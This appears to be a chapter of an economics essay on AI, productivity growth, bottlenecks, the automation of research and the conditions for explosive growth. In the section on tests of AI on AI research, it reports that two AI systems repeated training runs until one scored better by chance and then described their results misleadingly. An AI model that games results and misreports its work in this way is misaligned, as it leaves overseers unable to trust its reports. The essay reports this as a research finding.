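The oil crises of the 1970s came close to the example in which inputs can't move. Crude oil cost $3.50 a barrel in 1972 and $37 at its peak in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that world crude oil production fell 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980, while spending on crude rose from 1.8% of world GDP to 7.6%.

By the simple rule, the loss of output is 1.8% × 13% = 0.23%. To allow for the rise in oil's share, Baqaee and Farhi use the average of the shares before and after the change, which is 4.7%. This raises the estimated loss to 0.61%, almost three times as much.

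The size of the supply cut is uncertain because it depends on what production would otherwise have been. But the ratio between the two estimates depends only on the spending shares, which are easier to measure. If the supply cut was the only reason oil's share rose, σ was about 0.08, so the 0.1 in the example is a plausible value for oil over a few years. By 1986, oil's share had returned to its pre-crisis level.

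Baqaee and Farhi also measured how much the movement of spending toward slow-growing industries reduced US productivity growth. TFP grew by 68% between 1948 and 2014. It would have grown by 87% if each industry had kept its 1948 sales share, so the change in shares removed more than a fifth of that growth. The calculation counts every change in sales shares, so it includes the effects of rising incomes as well as prices. It also assumes that each industry's productivity would have grown just as fast if spending had not moved, which may not be true if larger industries do more research.

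### How intermediate goods multiply gains and losses

Jones (2011), in *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development*, asks why income per person in the richest countries is more than 50 times that in the poorest. Part of the answer is that problems spread between industries. If a country generates electricity inefficiently, banking and construction become more expensive. This makes it harder to finance and build new dams, so electricity becomes more expensive still.

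Suppose intermediate goods account for a share m of the value of production, and inputs combine with σ = 1. Part of any gain in production becomes intermediate goods, which raise production again. These rounds add up, as reinvestment does in Zeira's model, and the total gain is 1/(1 − m) times the first gain. If m is one half, this multiplier is 2. Reinvestment in capital, with a capital share of one third, multiplies the gain by another 1.5, so the total multiplier is 3. Doubling productivity therefore raises output eightfold (2³), compared with 2.8-fold (2^1.5) without intermediate goods.

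Suppose differences in investment and similar factors would alone make one country four times as rich as another, and that it is also twice as productive. The income gap would be about 11-fold without intermediate goods, but is 32-fold with them. A small advantage at each stage of production can therefore compound into a very large income gap.

Problems at a supplier can limit a firm's output even when the firm owns that supplier. In Jones's example, a carmaker buys its steel and rubber suppliers. It no longer purchases these materials from other firms, but theft or delay at any stage still reduces the number of cars it can sell.

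The multiplier applies only when firms get more out of all their inputs, including materials. Acemoglu's estimate already expresses AI's cost savings as a share of GDP, so multiplying it by 2 would count the same gain twice. If AI also reduced wasted materials, for example by helping bakers use less flour, that would be an additional gain.

When σ is below 1, the multiplier is smaller for gains and larger for losses than at σ = 1. Suppose labour and materials can't replace each other (σ = 0), half of production goes back into making other goods, and capital is fixed. If productivity doubles, output available for final use triples, whereas at σ = 1 it would quadruple. If productivity halves, nothing is left for final use because all output goes to replacing the materials used up in production. At σ = 1, output for final use would fall to a quarter of its original level.

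Jones also included weak links in the full model, but found their effects harder to measure and often smaller than expected. Firms and consumers can usually replace some goods with others, which offsets part of the damage from the weakest inputs.

### Uneven gains from AI across sectors

*Miracle or Myth?*, an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), projects that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth over a decade. It combines a model of the links between sectors with estimates of how much workers gain from AI in individual tasks, how many tasks in each sector AI can help with, and how quickly firms will adopt it.

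The total is the sum of three effects. Higher productivity within sectors raises output directly. Cheaper intermediate goods pass some of the benefit on to other sectors. Slow-growing sectors may become a larger share of GDP, which reduces the total, as Baumol described.

The third effect depends on how unevenly AI helps different sectors. Filippucci and colleagues expect the largest gains in knowledge-intensive services such as finance, information technology and professional advice. If AI makes a quarter of the economy 40% more productive and does nothing for the rest, total output should rise by 8.8% according to Hulten's theorem.

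| | σ = 0.9 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs move freely | 8.7% | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| No inputs move | 8.6% | 7.7% | 3.1% |

If every sector became 8.8% more productive, total output would rise by 8.8% at any σ. When productivity gains are uneven, the rise in output falls far short of 8.8% only if σ is very low and inputs can't move between sectors. This matches what Filippucci and colleagues found in their later study of 65 US industries.

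*Miracle or Myth?* compares five scenarios. In two, demand responds fairly strongly to prices and inputs move freely between sectors. In the other three, demand hardly responds and inputs can't change sectors, so gains concentrated in a few services raise total output by less. One of these three also assumes that AI improves robots, which extends the gains to manual work. The total gain is then larger because fewer sectors fall behind. Robots that brought only modest savings could therefore be quite valuable if they improved the sectors that limit the others.

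The assumption that no inputs change sectors for ten years is probably too strict. New workers can choose growing industries even if older workers stay where they are, and firms replace much of their equipment within a decade. The pessimistic scenarios are more plausible for the first few years of rapid progress than for the full ten years.

Later OECD studies extend the analysis to other countries. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) projects the largest gains for countries such as the United States and Britain, which specialise in finance and information technology and adopt AI relatively quickly. Projected gains in several other G7 countries are up to 50% smaller.

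In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) add trade between countries, using a model based on later work by Baqaee and Farhi. In the main scenario, AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did and adds 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country.

Trade allows a country to benefit from AI it doesn't use, because it can import cheaper goods and services. But if its competitors adopt AI and it doesn't, its exports become less competitive. In the model, countries that rely only on AI adoption abroad therefore make moderate gains. They can do better if their firms learn from foreign suppliers that adopted AI earlier.

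## Research steps that machines cannot yet do

Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise TFP by 0.66% over ten years leaves out any effect on research, because he thought large advances of that kind were unlikely within that time (quoted in Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026, *AI in Science*). If AI did speed up research, the effect on growth could be much larger, because every industry can use a new idea. But some research tasks still need people, and these may limit how much AI speeds up research.

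### Automating part of research

An idea production function relates new technology to research inputs and existing knowledge. Aghion and colleagues put tasks into a standard one. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of technology = R / A^h.

A is the level of technology, R is the output of research, and h measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If h is 1, each doubling of technology doubles the research needed for the same growth rate. R is a CES function of research tasks with σ below 1, and machines do a share β of those tasks. Once the output of the machines' tasks is plentiful, only the researchers' tasks limit R. R then approaches C · S, where S is the number of researchers and C is (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)), as in the model of goods production.

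Suppose h is 1 and the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, so technology also grows by 1%. Machines then take over half of the remaining research tasks at once. At σ = 0.5, R quadruples and growth jumps to 4%. But faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so growth falls to 3.1% after ten years and 1.8% after fifty, and eventually returns to 1%. Technology ends up four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been.

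Growth stays higher only if automation continues. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining research tasks each year, and the supply of machines keeps up, the long-run growth rate of technology is

(growth of researchers + x/(1 − σ)) / h.

An x of 0.5% would raise growth in the example from 1% to 2%.

With σ at 1, even a one-time rise in automation would raise growth permanently. With σ above 1, building more machines would make growth explode even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues consider this a reason to focus on values below 1.

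In a model that separates research into tasks, more copies of an AI system don't help with a task that the system can't do. In a model without tasks, researchers' contributions add up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that enough first-year computer science students would then do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

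### A laboratory with a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, later applied the task model to single laboratories and fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He asks how much faster a laboratory with a fixed budget would make progress if AI improved. He takes wages and machine prices as given, which is reasonable because research and development is only about 3% of the economy.

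The answer depends on the share of tasks that machines do (β), how good they are at those tasks, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another (σ). Let v be how much of a task a dollar buys from a machine, compared with a dollar spent on researchers. The laboratory uses a machine only if v is at least 1. If it divides its budget in the best way, its speed compared with a laboratory that has only people is

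speed = [β · v^(−(1−σ)) + (1 − β)]^(−1/(1−σ)).

(Machines are better at some tasks than at others, so v is an average. When σ is below 1, the tasks they do worst count most.)

The machines' share of the budget, s, is the first term in the brackets divided by the total. If v rises by 1%, that term falls by (1 − σ)% and the total falls by s(1 − σ)%, which the outer exponent converts into an s% increase in the speed of progress. A 1% improvement in machines makes their tasks 1% cheaper, which saves s% of the budget, and the laboratory spends the savings on more of every task.

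The next table assumes that machines do half the tasks and σ is 0.5.

| Value of machines for the money (v) | Machines' share of the budget | Speed compared with an all-human laboratory | Gain from machines that are another 1% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 33% | 1.8 | 0.33% |
| 100 | 9% | 3.3 | 0.09% |
| no limit | 0% | 4 | none |

The limit is (1/(1 − β))^(1/(1−σ)), or 2² = 4. The formula for a single movable input applies because the laboratory can spend on researchers whatever it saves on machines. Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve, gives a limit of 2 for the same case, holding the amount of the other tasks fixed.

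Laboratories already use machines. About two thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to people, so s is at most one third, as in the second row. If s is one third, perfecting everything machines already do would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25. But much of the remaining third pays for buildings, materials and equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI accounted for half of that third, perfect AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.44.

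### How much of research AI has to take over

For larger gains, AI has to take over tasks from researchers, which helps only if the AI is good value. Machines with a v of 1 could take over every remaining task without speeding up progress. With a v of 4, full automation in the example would make research 2.25 times as fast as in the second row, the same gain as if machines did their existing tasks perfectly.

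When AI both takes over more tasks and gets better at them, the gains can be very large. Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, because the Industrial Revolution raised growth by a factor of 10 to 20. The next table starts from the second row of the table above and shows what a tenfold acceleration would require.

| Share of researchers' current tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up with perfect machines | Improvement in machines needed for a tenfold speed-up |
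|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.25 | impossible |
| 25% | 4 | impossible |
| 50% | 9 | impossible |
| 60% | 14 | 116-fold |
| 80% | 56 | 11-fold |
| 100% | no limit | 4.4-fold |

To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to take over at least 53% of researchers' tasks, however good it was at them. Above that share, the ability it needs falls quickly as it takes over more tasks. Jones uses this result to assess the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI will amount to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of researchers' tasks can't be done on a computer, even millions of these geniuses would not achieve the tenfold speedup.

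A much smaller acceleration could still matter a great deal. If TFP growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, a factor of 1.44, productivity after 150 years would be 47 times today's level instead of 15 times. But the faster growth would have to last all 150 years. Jones notes that the initial gain from better AI shrinks if ideas get harder to find, as they do in the model by Aghion and colleagues, so AI would have to keep improving or keep taking over tasks throughout that time.

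### How strongly research tasks depend on one another

Jones takes the σ of 0.5 from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They compared who was on research teams with how successful the teams' papers and patents were, across hundreds of fields. Their estimate of σ was below 1 in every field and about 0.5 in the median one. This evidence is useful but indirect, because it concerns how much researchers depend on one another, and AI could be easier or harder to combine with people than another colleague is.

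The share of researchers' tasks that AI would need to take over to make a tenfold speed-up possible depends on σ. It is 53% at σ = 0.5, but only about 30% at σ = 2/3, a value Jones also considers.

The history of scientific instruments also suggests that σ is low. Telescopes and microscopes improved enormously on the human eye, but astronomers still don't know what dark matter is, and many diseases still have no cure. In a comment on Jones's paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall gives the example of particle physics, where computers transformed some of the main tasks but people still do a large share of the important ones. New instruments can also create new tasks for people, so the automated share may rise slowly even while machines keep taking over old ones.

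Jones suggests using AI benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, to measure the model's inputs for each field. Most benchmarks report the average share of correct answers, which can be misleading for research. An AI system that gets 98% of exam questions right would complete a project of 50 essential steps without a mistake only 36% of the time.

PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to what the model needs. It tests AI systems on replicating 20 machine learning papers and divides the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks. The best system at the time completed 21% of them. If the tasks were equally important and people did the rest, perfectly automating that 21% could make replication at most 1.6 times as fast at σ = 0.5. AI has improved greatly since, so the share is surely higher now. Researchers could also estimate σ by giving teams more help with some tasks than with others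 and measuring how much faster they finish.

### Mathematics, laboratories and clinics

The share of tasks that AI can do varies widely between fields. It should be especially high in mathematics, where almost all of the work is thinking, writing and checking. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, which the company's AI had found. A computer had checked every step of the proof, which the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A month earlier, OpenAI had published solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. These results are strong evidence that AI can find proofs, but much weaker evidence that it can choose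 good questions, since people supplied the problems.

Drug research involves many steps outside a computer. Scientists must find a promising protein, work out its shape, design a compound that acts on it, and then test the compound in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, made the second step cheap and won its creators a share of a Nobel Prize. But if that step had taken 5% of a project's budget, perfecting it would speed up progress by only 11% at σ = 0.5. Similarly, DeepMind's GNoME system predicted about ten times as many stable materials as people already knew of, but researchers must still make these materials and work out their uses.

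Clinical trials may limit progress even more than the model suggests, because a laboratory can't always speed them up by spending the money it saves elsewhere. Suppose a new drug takes four years to design and six to test. If AI made the design instant, the laboratory could use its savings to test more drugs at once and so produce more of them, but each drug would still take six years. Agrawal and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, who hopes to cut drug design time from about ten years to months or even weeks. They warn that experiments and trials may hold back output for a long time.

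Their own model has four stages: choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a solution and testing it. The productivity of science is the product of a team's productivity in each stage. Every stage is therefore essential, but a stage that doesn't improve does not cap overall productivity as it would in Jones's model. If design became ten times as productive, science as a whole would too, even if testing never improved. In Jones's model, with four equally important tasks and σ at 0.5, the same improvement would make research only about 1.5 times as fast. Jones's model seems closer to drug research, where untested compounds can pile up waiting for trials.

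Agrawal and colleagues expect human judgment to be the hardest part of research to automate, especially where data are scarce. Their examples of judgment include weighing conflicting goals and guessing what caused an unexpected result. They assume judgment will remain the hardest part for roughly the next ten years, but do not rule out that AI will eventually match people at it.

Uneven progress between fields creates what Benjamin Jones calls a "double bottleneck". The slowest tasks hold back each field, and the slowest fields then hold back the economy. If research sped up tenfold in only half of all fields, economic growth could rise at first and then slow, as in the earlier example of automated goods and human services. Similarly, a cure for cancer would still leave people exposed to heart disease and dementia.

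### Computing power and researchers in AI research

Research on AI takes place almost entirely on computers, so it may have few steps that AI can't do. But researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. If AI multiplied the number of researchers while the supply of chips stayed the same, the gain would depend on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments per researcher.

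Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022), assumed an elasticity of 1 between computing power and scientists in their main model. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), tried to measure it with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared the computing power each company used per employee with the cost of its employees relative to computing power.

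Computing power became much cheaper relative to labour, and companies used so much more of it that the estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58. On this estimate, researchers and computing power are substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then allowed for the growing size of AI models, because an experiment large enough to be informative in 2016 may reveal little about the models of 2024. They replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models. The cost of such experiments rose faster than wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

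The next table shows how much difference this makes. It assumes that researchers and computing power (or experiments) are equally important at first, and that AI then multiplies research labour by 100.

| Estimate by Whitfill and Wu | Elasticity | Research output with 100 times as much labour |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power, main estimate | 2.58 | 35 times |
| Computing power, only data since 2020 | 1.49 | 22 times |
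| Computing power, prices calculated differently | 0.89 | 7 times |
| Large experiments, main estimate | about 0 | no change |

Neither main estimate is reliable. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on computing power for research, so they assumed it was always one third of the amount used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge.

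The higher estimate has problems too. If computing power alone were the right measure, allowing for the size of models should not have changed the result. The elasticity also falls below 1 when prices are calculated differently, so even the first approach does not consistently show that the two are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised experiments, which could provide much better evidence.

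AI might also make each experiment more useful. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A shortage of computing power would then matter less, even with an elasticity near zero, but only if AI is better than people at learning from small experiments.

Running the AI researchers also takes computing power. Tadepalli models this use but not experiments. The model's σ of 0.61 describes how easily one research task can substitute for another, so it doesn't show which of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates is right.

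### Tests of AI on AI research

Companies already use AI for much of their research. According to the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute published in November 2026, AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

AI helps most clearly when a task has a well-defined goal. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model, Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If such work took up 30% of a researcher's time and nothing else changed, the researcher would complete a project only about 15% faster.

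*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a much more open-ended test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way of training a model. It compared their methods with a recent one by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither system had seen that method or had internet access.

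GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. The system seems to have got this result by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both systems repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both described their results misleadingly.

Two newer systems, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about the human method during their training but still failed to match it fully. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one invention, so it can't show what share of AI research can be automated. Owen and Bye also expect rapid progress.

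The misleading reports also matter for the economics, because chaining tasks, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues, saves much less time if people have to check every training run for inflated results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, points to a similar weakness. Agents did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had worked on those questions rejected both results. The team's follow-up essay in AI as Normal Technology, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, names creativity and judgment as the main gaps. It adds that computing power and data from real-world experiments could become bottlenecks once AI closes them.

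Researchers need a list of tasks to track the automated share over time. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI can automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgments, and the list doesn't yet include the cost of each task, which the growth model would need.

OpenAI uses a version of this list to track its own research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that experiments per researcher at the company reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI's researchers also had more computing power by then, so we can't tell from the record how much of the increase came from AI. The company expects tasks that are hard to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' work, much as Baumol's slow sector takes up a growing share of the workforce.

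## When automated research can outrun the bottlenecks

A laboratory with a fixed budget can speed up its research only to a limit. A whole economy can also increase the budget, because better technology raises output and part of the extra output pays for more machines to do research. Diminishing returns counteract this growth, because each advance makes the next one harder to find.

### Growth explosions before full automation

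Aghion and colleagues worked out which force is stronger when σ is 1. Let α be the automated share of tasks in goods production and β the automated share in research. Let d measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, as h did in their earlier model.

Suppose technology improves by 1%. After reinvestment, output and capital rise by 1/(1 − α)%, as in Zeira's model. Laboratories get their share of the new machines, so research effort rises by β/(1 − α)%. That is enough to maintain the old growth rate even if technology has become β/((1 − α)d)% more advanced. If this figure is above 1%, research effort grows faster than ideas get harder to find, and growth speeds up. Growth therefore explodes if

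β > d · (1 − α).

If d is 1 and machines do half the tasks in goods production, output becomes infinite at a finite date (a Type II explosion) if machines also do just over half of the research tasks. People would still be doing almost half of all the work. If d is instead 3.1, roughly what Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 for the US economy as a whole, an explosion would require machines to do 68% of the tasks in goods production even if research were fully automated.

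When σ is below 1 and a fixed share of research tasks is left to people, growth can't explode, because those tasks eventually limit research.

The published proof of the result for σ = 1 contained an error in its last step. Trammell found the error and supplied a correct proof. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) presents a simpler proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro found in December 2025.

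### Research sectors that help one another

Diminishing returns differ greatly between fields, so an average for the whole economy can mislead. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors that improve one another's productivity. In their application to AI, one sector improves software (the algorithms), another improves computing hardware, and the rest of research improves everything else. A separate sector produces goods and services.

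AI does some of the work in each sector. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficient the software is, how good the chips are and how much the economy spends on chips. This creates two feedback loops. In the technological loop, AI labour improves software and chips, which increases the amount of AI labour. In the economic loop, AI labour raises output, which pays for more chips.

A simplified version of their explosion condition adds up what the economy gets back from 1% more AI labour. If AI does a share β of the labour tasks in software research, effort there rises by β%, and software can become β/d% better. The same holds for hardware. In the rest of research, technology also improves by β/d%, and reinvestment raises output by that figure divided by the labour share. In production, output rises by β% once the economy has reinvested. Growth explodes if these gains together bring more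 than 1% of additional AI labour:

β₁/d₁ + β₂/d₂ + β₃/(d₃ · labour share) + β₄ > 1.

The four terms stand for software research, hardware research, other research and production. Davidson and colleagues base their values of d on Bloom's study and on a 2024 study of AI algorithms by Anson Ho and colleagues. With rounded values of this kind and a labour share of 60%, the terms are:

| Sector | d | Contribution to the sum if AI did all the sector's labour tasks |
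|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 |
| Other research | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Production of goods and services | – | 1 |

Hardware matters so much because chips have improved quickly relative to the growth in research effort. For decades the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year, while research effort grew by about 7%, so each 1% increase in effort accompanied about a 5% increase in transistors per chip.

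The contributions add up to about 7.5, so if AI did the same share of tasks in every sector, growth would explode once that share passed 13% (1/7.5). If AI worked only in software and hardware research, it would have to do 17% of the tasks there (1/6). If it worked only in hardware research, it would have to do 20% (1/5).

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues also report the 13% figure in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their column about the paper. They add that automating 8% of tasks would double long-run growth, so the effect of automation rises steeply near the threshold. They put the effect of automating a task in hardware research at about ten times the effect in final production. In the simplified condition, automating a hardware research task has only five times the effect of automating one in final production, but close to ten times the effect of automating one in other research.

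All of these thresholds assume that σ is 1, so no task left to people can become a bottleneck. That is a large part of why they are much lower than the threshold in Benjamin Jones's model, where σ is 0.5 and AI must take over 53% of researchers' tasks for a tenfold speed-up.

Trammell and Korinek conclude from a wider range of models that fully automating production would be enough to transform growth, but automating research alone might not be. The table also fits this conclusion, since outside software and hardware, even complete automation of research contributes only 0.5.

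### How fast automation must proceed when σ is below 1

With σ below 1, AI labour becomes less valuable as it grows more plentiful. Suppose σ is 0.5, and AI initially performs 13% of the tasks and accounts for 13% of labour spending in every sector. If AI labour grows tenfold, its share of labour spending falls to 1.5%. Another 1% of AI labour then raises a sector's total labour input by only 0.015%, compared with 0.13% at the start. Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening". They accept that these bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

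The simplified condition gives an idea of how fast that is. When AI labour is plentiful, the tasks left to people limit every sector. Each sector's labour input then grows at x/(1 − σ), where x is the pace of automation. According to the table, 1% more labour input in every sector eventually leads to 7.5% more AI labour. To sustain a given growth rate of AI labour, the pace of automation must therefore be

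x = (1 − σ)/7.5 × growth of AI labour.

If x is constant, growth settles at a constant rate. Growth can keep rising only if x rises too. Each doubling of AI labour must automate at least 4.5% of the remaining tasks at σ = 0.5, or 6.2% at σ = 0.3, no matter how quickly the doublings occur.

| Growth of AI labour | Remaining tasks to automate each year at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
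| Doubles every two years | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Doubles every year | 6.2% | 4.5% | 2.3% |
| Grows tenfold every year | 19% | 14% | 7% |

The last row is close to the current situation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that each year the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold and the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by two thirds. Together, these changes increase the supply of AI labour about tenfold a year.

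Past automation was much slower than this would require. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 1.7% of the remaining tasks have been automated each year in US private business since 1950, and 4.2% in the computer industry since 1987. At σ = 0.5, automating 1.7% a year could sustain a doubling of AI labour only about every 2.7 years. Even though their model lets automation speed up research, they find that growth accelerates "remarkably slow[ly]" because of weak links.

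Historical rates may be a poor guide, because earlier machines could not learn new tasks the way AI systems do. If more computing power let AI do more kinds of work, x would rise along with AI labour, as an explosion requires. But in the earlier example for Korinek and Suh's model, each doubling of the complexity that machines can handle automates only 2% of the remaining tasks. Even if each doubling of AI labour also automated 2%, that would be less than half of the 4.5% needed at σ = 0.5.

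Davidson and colleagues' reply to the bottleneck objection is mathematically correct, but it depends on a pace of automation that nobody has yet observed across the economy.

### A singularity within six years

In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, output becomes infinite within six years. They assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and they base the starting point on current trends in AI. The simulation leaves out bottlenecks (σ is 1).

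In the simplified condition, fully automated software research contributes exactly 1, which is only enough to keep growth steady. The 5% automation elsewhere adds 0.33, three quarters of it from hardware research. If σ were below 1 and the automated share outside software stayed at 5%, this 0.33 would shrink towards zero as AI labour became plentiful.

The result is also sensitive to returns in software. If d for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the sum would be just below 1 and growth would not explode. Davidson and colleagues call the simulation an illustrative back-of-the-envelope calculation and note that an economy only slightly above the threshold could take many decades to reach the explosion.

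### How well researchers can measure the returns

Economists estimate d by dividing the growth rate of research effort by the growth rate of the technology. Both rates are uncertain for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples every year, based on the growth of staff and chips, and list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve. The next table shows the d that each estimate implies and what would happen if AI did all software research, the supply of chips stayed fixed, and progress began at the estimated rate.

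| Estimated yearly improvement in algorithms | Implied d | Progress after full automation of software research |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 2.7 | slows down |
| 2.5-fold (the largest models) | 1.2 | slows down |
| 3-fold | 1 | continues at the same rate |
| 3.5-fold | 0.88 | explodes after 6.5 years |
| 10-fold | 0.48 | explodes after 10 months |

The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 3-fold from 3.5-fold, yet that difference separates steady progress from an explosion, so we can't tell from the software data which to expect. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%. It gives about 65% for the loop through better chip technology and 80% for the loop through building more chips. These figures are judgments, though their order seems reasonable.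 Cunningham and colleagues expect the economic loops to be slower, so the loop most likely to sustain acceleration may also take the longest to have a significant effect.

Another problem is that some new methods may pay off only with more training compute. The first two rows of the table suggest this, because algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which algorithmic improvements beyond a certain point are useless without more computing power. AI would then stop improving until companies built more chips, even if automated researchers discovered excellent algorithms. Past returns would overstate what software research can achieve by itself, because companies were expanding their computing power at the same time. But researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because computing power was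 growing. With a fixed supply, they might find other methods.

Cunningham, Halperin, Trammell and colleagues also tested whether AI research already sustains its own acceleration. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Historically, a gain of about 15% in algorithmic efficiency has raised a model's score by one point. If d is 1, a self-sustaining acceleration therefore requires each extra point to make AI research about 15% more productive.

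Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI tools had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic staff who answered a survey in 2026 estimated that AI tools had made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising. An average over more than a year could hide a recent increase, so the estimate is better evidence about the past than about the newest systems.

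### Physical limits and research that needs experiments

Better returns to research would not help if experiments could not keep up, but how much this matters depends on the sector. Clinical trials and field tests mostly affect research outside computing, and removing that research from the sum raises the 13% threshold only to about 14%. Removing hardware research, which requires engineers to manufacture and test new chips, would raise the threshold to 39%.

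Software research needs computing power for experiments, as Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates showed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) adds that a shortage of training data could slow it too. In the model by Davidson and colleagues, the economic loop eases the shortage of computing power by paying for more chips. This takes longer than improving software, and it works only if AI earns enough revenue or attracts enough investment.

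AI may also improve only some of the algorithms that a system needs. Suppose training a model requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency then doubles but rises no further, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a "growth spurt", which could look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. They expect AI to help most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Even a lasting acceleration in those problems might do little for the rest of the economy if the resulting abilities were narrow.

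Aghion and colleagues raise a related objection that applies even when machines do every task. Computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, but power plants have improved only modestly. The laws of thermodynamics limit how efficient power plants can become, and a superintelligent AI could not change those laws. If energy is an essential input, getting more of it would require building more power plants.

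Aghion and colleagues also consider the incentives to do research. In one of their models, each innovation requires a step by machines followed by a step by people. When machines finish their step almost instantly, a new product earns profits only briefly before the next one replaces it. Companies then have little reason to pay human researchers, and growth could slow. This objection applies only while people still do an essential part of the research.

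Davidson and colleagues reply that they have shown that an explosion is possible, not that it will happen. They agree that human tasks, the physical difficulty of building computing power and the pace of automation will affect whether and how fast growth speeds up. They stress that economists can measure the main quantities, which are the labour share, the returns to research and the automated share.

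### The time that each round of feedback takes

In these models, feedback is continuous, so a slightly better AI system immediately does slightly better research. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such round the generation time, and shows that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

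For example, if each round of improvement takes six months and makes AI ten times as capable, capability rises 100-fold a year but is finite at every date. It would still be finite if the rounds brought a 10-fold improvement, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. But if the first round takes six months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into one year. Capability would then grow to infinity by the end of that year, even if each round added only the same fixed amount.

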